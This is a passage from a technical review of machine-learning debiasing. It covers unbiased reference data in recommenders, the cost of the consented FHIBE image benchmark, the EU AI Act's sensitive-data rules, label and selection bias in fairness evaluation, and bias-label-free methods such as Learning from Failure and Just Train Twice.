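AutoDebias clearly improved the top five recommendations on Yahoo! R3, but on Coat it was no better than the doubly robust method. Most of the gain on Yahoo! R3 came from learning the weights v_{ui} of the invented ratings. Without this, NDCG@5 was only 0.581. For songs a user hadn't rated, the method learned an invented rating of −0.91 on a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like). Much of what it learned from the random slice may therefore be that people dislike most songs picked at random. This doesn't show in the ordinary log because people tend to rate songs they like.

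Chen and colleagues present AutoDebias as a method for mixed and even unknown biases. That claim is reasonable for any bias that makes the log differ from the random slice, since nobody has to identify the bias beforehand, but AutoDebias can't detect a bias that affects both equally. In a simulation in which both the choice of items and their position on the list distorted the data, it reached an NDCG@5 of 0.707, compared with 0.648 for a method designed for those two biases.

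Testing on random data can also give misleading results. Researchers usually calculate Recall@5, the share of a user's liked items that the model ranks in its top five, by ranking only the items in the random slice. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, point out that this is much easier than ranking the full catalogue. If a user has responded to 80 random videos out of 3,327, being in the top five of the 80 is roughly like being in the top 208 of the full catalogue. They propose ranking the full catalogue and counting how many of the liked items in the random slice make the top five.

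They checked this on KuaiRec, a small dataset with every user's response to every video. The usual calculation ranked DNS first of five methods, although its true Recall@5 was the lowest (0.024, against 0.026 with no correction and 0.032 for AutoDebias). The new calculation ranked the best and worst methods correctly. On Yahoo! R3, it still put AutoDebias (0.055) ahead of no correction (0.013). The doubly robust method and simple inverse-probability weighting both scored below 0.01, worse than no correction.

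### What does random exposure cost?

Users see worse recommendations while unbiased data is being collected. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared recommended and random exposure in KuaiRand for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a recommended video and 13% of a random one. About a quarter of the difference between the category averages came from the system showing some videos more often than others. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same video under both kinds of exposure, as one would expect if the system is good at matching videos to people.

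Wang and colleagues warn that random exposure can severely damage a platform's revenue, which helps explain why so little of the data comes from random exposure. KuaiRand, for example, has about 270 ordinary responses for each random one.

However, a platform may not need to collect random data all the time. Zhang and colleagues used random exposures from April to correct the average viewing figures for each category of video, and tested the corrections on random exposures from the first eight days of May. The remaining error was 0.025 with a separate correction for each category and 0.053 with one overall correction. The April data was therefore still useful a week later, but the study was too short to show how quickly such data goes out of date.

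Other methods try to train without random data. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trains on biased KuaiRand logs and simulates the random exposure, but still uses real random data for validation and testing. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) proposes recording which items appeared together, so that a model can learn which of them a person chose. In its experiments, only models of this kind reduced the bias caused by items competing for attention. But a record of what people saw gives no direct information about items they never saw.

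### Paying people for their photographs

A platform can choose at random which video someone sees. Because no one can randomly assign a person's age or ancestry, building a balanced set of photographs requires finding enough people from each group.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They all signed consent forms and can withdraw their photographs at any time without losing their payment. The companies that recruited them had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. People reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas many earlier datasets relied on annotators' guesses.

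The team bought 28,703 photographs for about $308,500 and used just over a third of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person in the picture might not have been the one who submitted it. Quality control, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per published photograph, not including the time of the project's 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

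Paying fairly may have encouraged fraud. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. The suspicious photographs were more likely to show people who were older, had lighter skin or had European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing these photographs changed the demographic balance of the dataset.

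According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the project aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the final set over-represents younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry. The project also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). Illinois, Texas and Washington have special laws on biometric data, which may be one reason for their exclusion.

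FHIBE is far too small to train a modern image model from scratch. Collecting as many usable photographs as CelebA's training set contains, at FHIBE's price and rejection rate, would cost almost $5 million for the photographs alone. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet scale to training data.

The terms of use also forbid training on FHIBE, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. This exception may allow methods like DFR. Using FHIBE as the reference set for importance weighting would be riskier, because people in it are usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the image than people in photographs from the web.

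FHIBE is better suited to testing, but its small size is a limitation there too. Dividing people by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photographs each. Results can also depend on the test set. Person-detection models were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, another image dataset. For one of these models, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone among FHIBE photographs that showed most of the body. A dataset with correct skin tone labels can therefore still give misleading results if it doesn't record how much of each person is visible.

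### When does the law allow it?

Suppose a bank wants to check whether its credit-scoring system disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin. It needs to know the applicants' ethnic origin, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using this information unless a specific exception applies. The same prohibition covers data about health, religion and sexual orientation. It does not cover age and gender, although they are still personal data.

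Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems such as those for credit scoring, to check their data for harmful biases and take steps to correct them. The article's fifth paragraph allowed these providers to use sensitive data for this purpose, but only if it was strictly necessary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these added groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Everyone who uses the permission must meet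 six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- There are technical limits on reusing the data, and the security measures are state of the art.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
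- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

An organisation can't rely on this permission to publish a shared benchmark, because no other party may have access to the data. FHIBE relies on consent instead. The deletion rule may also force a company to collect the data again for its next model. The permission doesn't oblige applicants to tell the bank their ethnic origin, so those who do may not be typical.

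The strict necessity test was disputed. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data should still be allowed only when strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated this test.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties in Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so providers can start preparing. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but at the start of July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

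### Costly, unlawful or unknown

The bank could face three different obstacles, and a solution to one may do nothing for the others.

Collecting unbiased data costs money. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, just as a video platform learns how people respond only to the videos it shows. The bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but more of them would probably default. It could collect more data with a larger budget, or use a better method that needs less.

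If the law doesn't allow the bank to record applicants' ethnic origin, spending more money won't help. The bank needs the applicants' consent, a legal exception such as Article 4a, or a method that works without this information.

The hardest case is a bias that nobody suspects. For example, the system might give low scores to people who have recently moved house. The bank can't balance its data by a feature it hasn't thought of, whatever its budget and legal position. Random lending would partly help by removing the effect of the bank's past decisions on who appears in the data, but the bank still wouldn't know which applicants the system treats badly.

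Detailed records make such a discovery more likely. Using FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues found that models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because the models handled grey and white facial hair badly. They could trace the problem because the dataset included facial hair colour, which someone had decided in advance to record.

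## What if the labels or the reference data are themselves biased?

A dataset can contain the right mix of people and still have the wrong labels. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 people, 500 of whom are qualified for a job, but the records list 200 of those 500 as unqualified. A classifier that labels everyone correctly will differ from the records on those 200 people, so it scores 80% when tested against them. A classifier that copies the records scores 100%, although it is wrong about one person in five.

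Validation and test sets usually come from the same records. A developer who compares settings on such a validation set will choose the classifier that reproduces the recorded labels, including the errors, and the test results will seem to confirm the choice. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If 20% of one group's labels are wrong and every other group's labels are correct, a perfect classifier has a measured worst-group accuracy of 80%, while a classifier that reproduces the records has 100%.

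Even a balanced set of 300 people listed as qualified and 300 listed as unqualified would include about 86 qualified people wrongly listed as unqualified. Adding more records of the same kind would make estimates more precise but would not remove this error.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness metrics treat the labels in the evaluation set as true. Papers often acknowledge that the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

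### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Researchers often find that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Label bias can produce this result even when the fairer classifier is the better one.

Suppose the example also includes a second group of 1,000 people, of whom 500 are qualified, and that this group's records are correct. The classifier that copies the records accepts 500 people from this group and 300 from the first. The perfect classifier accepts 500 from each, so it satisfies demographic parity, which requires accepting the same share of every group. Over both groups, switching from the copy to the perfect classifier lowers accuracy on the records from 100% to 90% but raises true accuracy from 90% to 100%.

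Parity alone doesn't ensure this gain, because a classifier can reach parity by accepting the wrong people. The table shows three classifiers' results in the group with incorrect records.

| Classifier | People accepted | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 300 | 100% | 80% |
| Accepts the 200 wrongly listed people too | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Accepts 200 unqualified people instead | 500 | 80% | 60% |

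The last two classifiers have the same acceptance rate and the same accuracy on the records. Only correct labels could show which is better.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), created datasets with both correct and biased labels. They generated some from scratch, making the correct label independent of group membership. For others they used COMPAS records on criminal defendants in a Florida county. They treated the recorded label, whether the person reoffended within two years, as correct and added biased labels. In most of the COMPAS tests, they also selected the test cases so that both groups had the same reoffending rate.

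They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the biased labels. For each level of bias, they used ten random datasets or, for COMPAS, ten random splits. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

The fairer classifiers scored higher than the ordinary one when measured against the unbiased labels, and the gap widened as the researchers added more label bias. They sometimes scored lower when measured against the biased labels, as in earlier studies.

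The result depends on assuming that the groups really have equal rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference between the groups in COMPAS, the fairness methods reduced accuracy when there was little label bias and improved it only when there was enough. The "unbiased" COMPAS labels also may not describe the real world accurately, since they count anyone the police did not catch within two years as not having reoffended. This doesn't invalidate the simulation, but the COMPAS results are not evidence about how biased the original labels were.

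Real datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, use one with 856 students. Its training labels are people's guesses about how well each student did at school, and its test labels are the students' actual results. The results are less biased than the guesses, but the researchers expect some bias to persist in them too. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, cite an earlier experiment with two sets of labels, and the simulations by Wick and colleagues, as confirmation that biased measurements can create a false trade-off.

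### Wrong labels and missing people

Favier and colleagues explain why enforcing parity can correct label bias but can fail under selection bias, where some people are missing from the data. Wrong labels don't change who is in the dataset, so if equal shares of the two groups are truly qualified, a perfect classifier still accepts equal shares of them in the biased data. When people are missing, this is no longer true.

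For example, suppose that each of two groups has 500 people with experience, of whom 80% are qualified, and 500 without, of whom 20% are qualified. Half of each group is qualified. Now suppose that half the qualified people in one group are missing from the data. This leaves 300 people with experience and 450 without. A model that still gives everyone the correct probability predicts that

(300 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.2) / 750 = 44%

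of this group are qualified, compared with 50% of the other. The correct model therefore looks unfair on the biased data. A method that forces the two averages to be equal has to raise the first group's scores above their true values.

Wick and colleagues observed this overshoot. They kept label bias at 20% and removed more and more positive examples of the protected group from the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two of the fairness methods, which relied on statistics from the training data, became unfair to the other group instead, and all three lost accuracy.

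The remaining method stayed accurate and almost perfectly fair. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

(p̄_protected − p̄_other)²,

where each p̄ is the average predicted probability of a positive label in that group. The method calculates these averages on a separate collection of unlabelled examples that has no selection bias. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called this a critical limitation, because it is not obvious how to obtain such examples. The method does still need clean data, though nobody has to label it. A representative sample of applicants is often easier to get than a correct judgement of each one.

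Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model can't infer a person's group from its predictions. In simulations by Favier and colleagues, it gave the best overall results under label bias but put one group at a disadvantage under selection bias. Their theory predicted that reweighing, which weights the training examples so that label and group become independent, would do well under selection bias, but it did worse than expected. They suspect that their random-forest classifier responds only weakly to such weights. The theory is therefore better at explaining why enforcing parity can overshoot than at predicting which method will work.

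### Trading clean data for a model of the bias

Someone who knows how the bias arose may be able to undo it even without clean data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. They prove that, for certain biases, the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement on the biased data is also the best classifier for the true distribution.

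They assume an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, B, with the following properties:

- The best classifier accepts the same share of both groups. It also has the same error rate in both, and its errors fall at random, so equal shares of the groups are truly qualified.
- The data on group A are correct.
- Qualified and unqualified people in group B may go missing at different rates. Some of the remaining qualified people then get the label "unqualified".
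- Within group B, a person's chance of going missing or getting the wrong label doesn't depend on any other feature.
- There is unlimited training data.

Suppose group A has 3,000 people, of whom 1,500 are qualified, and group B has 1,000, of whom 500 are qualified. The records wrongly list 300 of those 500, chosen at random, as unqualified. A classifier can use the features to tell who is qualified, but not who has the wrong label. With standard training, it will reject everyone in group B, because rejecting them all contradicts the records for 200 people, while accepting the 500 qualified people contradicts them for 300.

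Equal opportunity rules this out unless the classifier also rejects everyone in group A. That would add 1,500 errors, for a total of 1,700. The correct classifier differs from the records on 300 people, so it has fewer measured errors. The reliable data on group A prevent the classifier from following the wrong labels in group B.

The general theorem has two conditions:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

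(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population and η is the best classifier's error rate. β₊ and β₋ are the shares of qualified and unqualified people in group B who remain in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining qualified people who get the wrong label. If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data than the correct classifier, and if the second fails, accepting everyone looks better. In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0, β₊ = β₋ = 1 and ν = 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.7 and 1.

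Both conditions hold for any amount of these biases, short of total, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below one third. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the result to cases where the best classifier's error rate varies from person to person, up to a limit. The user has to know the form of the bias but doesn't have to estimate its size (β₊, β₋ and ν).

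The recovery result no longer holds if the wrong labels depend on a feature that the classifier can use. Suppose the 300 people wrongly listed as unqualified are exactly the qualified people in group B without a degree. A classifier can then accept the 200 qualified people in group B who have degrees, along with all 1,500 qualified people in group A. It agrees with the records on everyone and satisfies equal opportunity on the records, because it accepts everyone listed as qualified in both groups. But it rejects 60% of the people in group B who are actually qualified. The fairness constraint has no effect here because it uses the biased labels to determine who is qualified.

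The choice of constraint also matters. Equalised odds has the same requirement as equal opportunity, but also requires a classifier to wrongly accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. With the random errors in the earlier example, the perfect classifier violates equalised odds because it accepts 300 of the 800 people listed as unqualified in group B and none of those in group A.

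Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate both when people are missing from the data and when labels are wrong. Their argument is convincing for missing people. If half of each group is qualified but half the qualified people in group B are missing, the perfect classifier accepts a third of the group B members in the data and half of group A, which violates parity. But wrong labels alone don't change the share of each group that is truly qualified, so the perfect classifier still satisfies parity, as Favier and colleagues show. Sharma and Deshpande also find conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier.

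Reweighting the data can fail when two biases cancel out in the totals. In an example by Blum and Stangl, scaled here to 1,200 people, 300 people in group B are qualified and 900 are not. Two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data, and half of the qualified people are wrongly labelled unqualified. The data then contain 600 people, of whom 150 are labelled qualified. This is a quarter, the same as the true share, so a method that compares the totals with group A's makes no correction. Rejecting the whole group then looks as accurate as judging everyone in it correctly, because each disagrees with 150 of the labels.

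*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) tests fairness methods by adding the biases from Blum and Stangl's model to the training data of several standard datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, while leaving the test data unchanged. Many standard methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of weighted training problems, were among the few that stayed stable. A plain logistic regression trained on clean data often beat most of the fairness methods trained on biased data, in both accuracy and fairness. Clean data therefore still helped, even though the biases came from a model with a known remedy.

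Jiang and Nachum (2019) make a similar trade in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that the person who assigned the labels was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. Under their model of this person, they calculate weights for the training examples and prove that training with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels.

### Can the data check the model?

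Replacing clean data with a model of the bias is safe only if the model is right. Favier and colleagues show that biased data can sometimes rule out such a model. One of their invented datasets lists how many men and women with each degree are labelled "qualified".

| Highest degree | Men listed as qualified | Women listed as qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
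| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If equal shares of men and women are truly qualified, label errors unrelated to a person's degree can't explain the whole difference between their labels, except by chance in so small a sample. Errors of this kind can't have affected the men's labels, because no man with only a bachelor's degree has the label and every man with a doctorate does. The true share for men would therefore be 71%. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have the label, so at least two-thirds of qualified women must have kept theirs. Since 27% of all the women have the label, at most 27% ÷ 2/3 = 41% can be qualified, which is below the 71% needed for equal shares.

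A different model fits the data exactly. It assumes that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, and that a third of the qualified women are wrongly labeled unqualified. The women's percentages should then be two-thirds of the men's at every degree level, which matches the data. This doesn't prove the model correct. Favier and colleagues find that whenever their models fit the data, more than one amount of bias is possible, and choosing between them requires outside information.

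### When the label measures the wrong thing

Label bias can arise even when every record is accurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year.

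The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

The algorithm predicted cost nearly equally accurately for both groups, but it was badly biased as a measure of illness. At the median risk score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same risk score.

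The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest causes including barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the developers had done, didn't prevent this.

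Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm rated highest risk.

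| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three algorithms were otherwise similar enough that a developer could have justified using any of them to predict need.

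More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model and its inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

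The new label may also be biased. Doctors have to see patients to diagnose them, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients, despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses were missing from the records, the true disparity was even larger. Test results such as blood pressure help confirm the finding because they measure the severity of disease more directly.

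Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar risk scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score ranges, it would have been 26.9%.

### Clean of one bias but not another

Fixing the labels leaves other biases in place, and a reference set that is clean of one shortcut may contain another. In the *ExMap* experiments on UrbanCars, correcting for the background made unusual objects more misleading. Li and colleagues (2023) had already found on the same dataset that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on the other. They named this the Whac-a-Mole effect (Alavi, 2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*).

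The two shortcuts can partly offset each other. If a car appears with a misleading object but on its usual background, the background helps the model reach the right answer. A model that learns to ignore the background loses this help and makes more mistakes on such pictures. Alavi analyses this mechanism in a simplified linear model. The model's accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds can improve at the same time, so a test set that varies only the background will show the improvement but not the added mistakes.

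A reference set can correct both shortcuts only if they don't predict the label in that set, either separately or together. Two types of car, two kinds of background and two kinds of object give eight groups. With ten two-valued features instead of two, there would be 2,048 groups. The rarest groups also become very small. If each shortcut independently matched the car type in 95% of pictures, both would fail to match it in only 0.25%, or 20 out of 8,000 pictures.

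A reference set can also be free of one kind of bias and still contain another. A hospital could build a reference set with equal numbers of Black and White patients at every level of cost. Race would then no longer predict cost, but cost would still be a biased measure of illness. An importance-weighting method would reproduce that bias along with the balanced numbers.

### Whose shares should the clean data have?

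Even with perfect labels and no shortcuts, which of two models is better can depend on the choice of target distribution. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of loan applicants. One model is right for 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority, and another is right for 88% and 80%. The first model is more accurate on the applicants (88% versus 87.2%), but the second is more accurate on the population (86.4% versus 86%).

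| Target | Minority share | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| Population | 20% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 80.0% | 84.0% |

The first model is better by the applicants' shares, and the second is better by the other two.

Using the groups' **shares among applicants** as the target leads to the most correct decisions if the pool of applicants stays the same, because these are the people the bank will decide about. These shares are also the easiest to measure. But the pool may be a result of past bias. If the bank has often turned down members of the minority, fewer of them will apply, and a model that serves them badly may discourage still more. The target would then give the minority less weight because the bank had driven some of its members away.

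**Population shares** make sense for a public service meant for everyone and for a bank that wants to undo the effects of earlier exclusion. Census figures can often supply them, with no need to collect new data. But some differences between applicants and the population are not unfair. Students and pensioners may apply for fewer mortgages because they want fewer, and giving them their population share would make the model less accurate for the people who do apply. Very small groups also still get very little weight.

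With **equal shares**, a failure in a small group counts as much as one in a large group, and each group has enough examples to measure accuracy, so this target is a sensible choice for a test set. It also doesn't depend on who happened to apply. But the result depends on how someone defines the groups, because splitting one group in two doubles its total weight. In training, equal shares can also skew a model's estimate of how common each label is, as happened when deep feature reweighting made a classifier predict malignancy for too many skin lesions.

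If a developer reports accuracy separately for each group, anyone can calculate overall accuracy for whichever group shares they prefer, so evaluation doesn't require choosing one set. Training a single model does require choosing what share of the data each group should make up. For a decision such as lending, the groups' shares among applicants are hard to defend unless there is some evidence that the bank's own conduct did not affect who applied.

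The share of qualified people within each group can be just as controversial. In the table of degrees, correcting the women's labels would raise their share from 27% to 41%. This would still be well below the men's 71% because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. Someone who thinks that only people with the same degree should have the same chances would call the corrected data clean, but someone who thinks the difference in degrees results from unfair treatment would disagree. More records of the same kind could not settle the disagreement.

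## Do methods that use no bias labels still depend on clean data?

Some debiasing methods train without a reference set or group labels. They let one model learn the bias, assume that the examples it gets wrong are mostly bias-conflicting, and give those examples more weight. Automatic feature reweighting, for instance, uses a network's own mistakes this way. But most of these methods still need group labels to choose their settings.

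### Why do mistakes point to the bias?

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, showed that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. They then trained a network to name the colour instead. The digit was now the spurious feature, but the network did not rely on it and scored 99.97%.

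When the bias was harmful, the network learned it first. The loss on bias-aligned examples, where the spurious feature points to the right label, quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it began to fall. A high loss early in training therefore suggests that an example conflicts with the bias.

In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to tell which source an X-ray came from, but a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

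That the bias is easier to learn remains an assumption, since inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious.

### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train two networks at the same time. The first is meant to become as biased as possible, so it uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. For larger q, the gradient of the ordinary loss is multiplied by p^q, which is small when the network is badly wrong.

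With the ordinary loss, an example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label, so the worst mistakes have the most influence. The strength is 0.99 for an example with p = 0.01 and 0.50 for one with p = 0.5. Multiplying by p^q, with q = 0.7, reduces these to 0.04 and 0.31. The network then learns little from the examples it gets badly wrong and becomes more confident in the pattern it learned first.

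The second network uses the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased),

where the two terms are the example's ordinary losses under the first and second networks. If a bias-aligned image has losses of 0.05 and 0.5, its weight is 0.09. If a bias-conflicting image has losses of 4 and 1, its weight is 0.8.

The table shows accuracy on test sets in which the spurious feature carries no information. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the spurious feature is a type of image corruption, such as noise or blur.

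| Dataset | Bias-aligned training images | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

So in 2020, a method trained without bias labels could beat group DRO, which was trained with all of them. However, both datasets are artificial, and each has a spurious feature that is very easy to learn.

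### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, is simpler because it identifies the difficult examples only once:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the data), before it can memorise the rare examples.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated λ times.

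Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the four usual benchmarks and tuned each method for worst-group accuracy. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
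| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the result on that dataset is less impressive than it looks.

The error sets caught most of the worst group, including 87.5% of the waterbirds on land and 94.7% of the blond men. But calculated from the reported rates, about 53% of the Waterbirds error set were waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned, and about three-quarters of the CelebA error set were blond women. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network gets these examples wrong because their labels are rare.

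The waterbirds on water seemed misplaced in the error set, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore depends on how many examples the error set takes from each group. Some of it comes from correcting the balance of labels as well as the spurious correlation.

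### Self-debiasing for language tasks

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) applied the idea to text in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. To check that language models also learn a bias first, they added a number to the second sentence in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. In one version, the number encoded the correct label in 90% of these pairs and was misleading in the rest. Early in training, the language model BERT scored 100% on test pairs with a correct code and almost 0% on pairs with a misleading one.

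Their method trains a copy of the main model on a small random sample of the data, going through it several times. This shallow model then predicts the labels of the remaining training examples. If it gives the correct label a probability p_b near 1, the example is probably one that a shortcut can solve. The main model can use this information in three ways:

- **Reweighting** multiplies the example's loss by 1 − p_b.
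- **Product of experts** adds the two models' log probabilities during training and fits the combined prediction to the label. The main model gains little from repeating what the shallow model already knows. At test time, it predicts alone.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains the main model to imitate an ordinary model's predictions, but makes those predictions less confident on examples the shallow model finds easy.

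The HANS test set contains sentence pairs such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat", where shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other. BERT scored 61.5% on it after standard training and 68.6% after reweighting with the shallow model. Reweighting with a model designed for this known bias gave 69.2%, so knowing the bias in advance added only 0.6 points.

Debiasing can greatly reduce performance on ordinary data. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, product of experts raised the F1 score for non-duplicates in a challenge set from 17.6 to 69.4, but lowered the score for duplicates in ordinary test data from 87.9 to 77.4. Gradually restoring the weight of the easy examples during training raised the ordinary score to 80.7 but lowered the challenge score to 59.8. How much weight to restore depends on how often the shortcut will fail in use, which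 the training data don't show.

*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that needs no separate shallow model. This version makes biased predictions from the main model's early layers and trains both parts together. It outperformed other debiasing methods on two of three language tasks.

### Group labels return in the validation set

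Just Train Twice needs values for T and λ as well as the usual settings. On Waterbirds it worked well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose all these values by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, and the table shows worst-group test accuracy for both. CVaR DRO, another method that trains without group labels, minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of examples with the highest losses.

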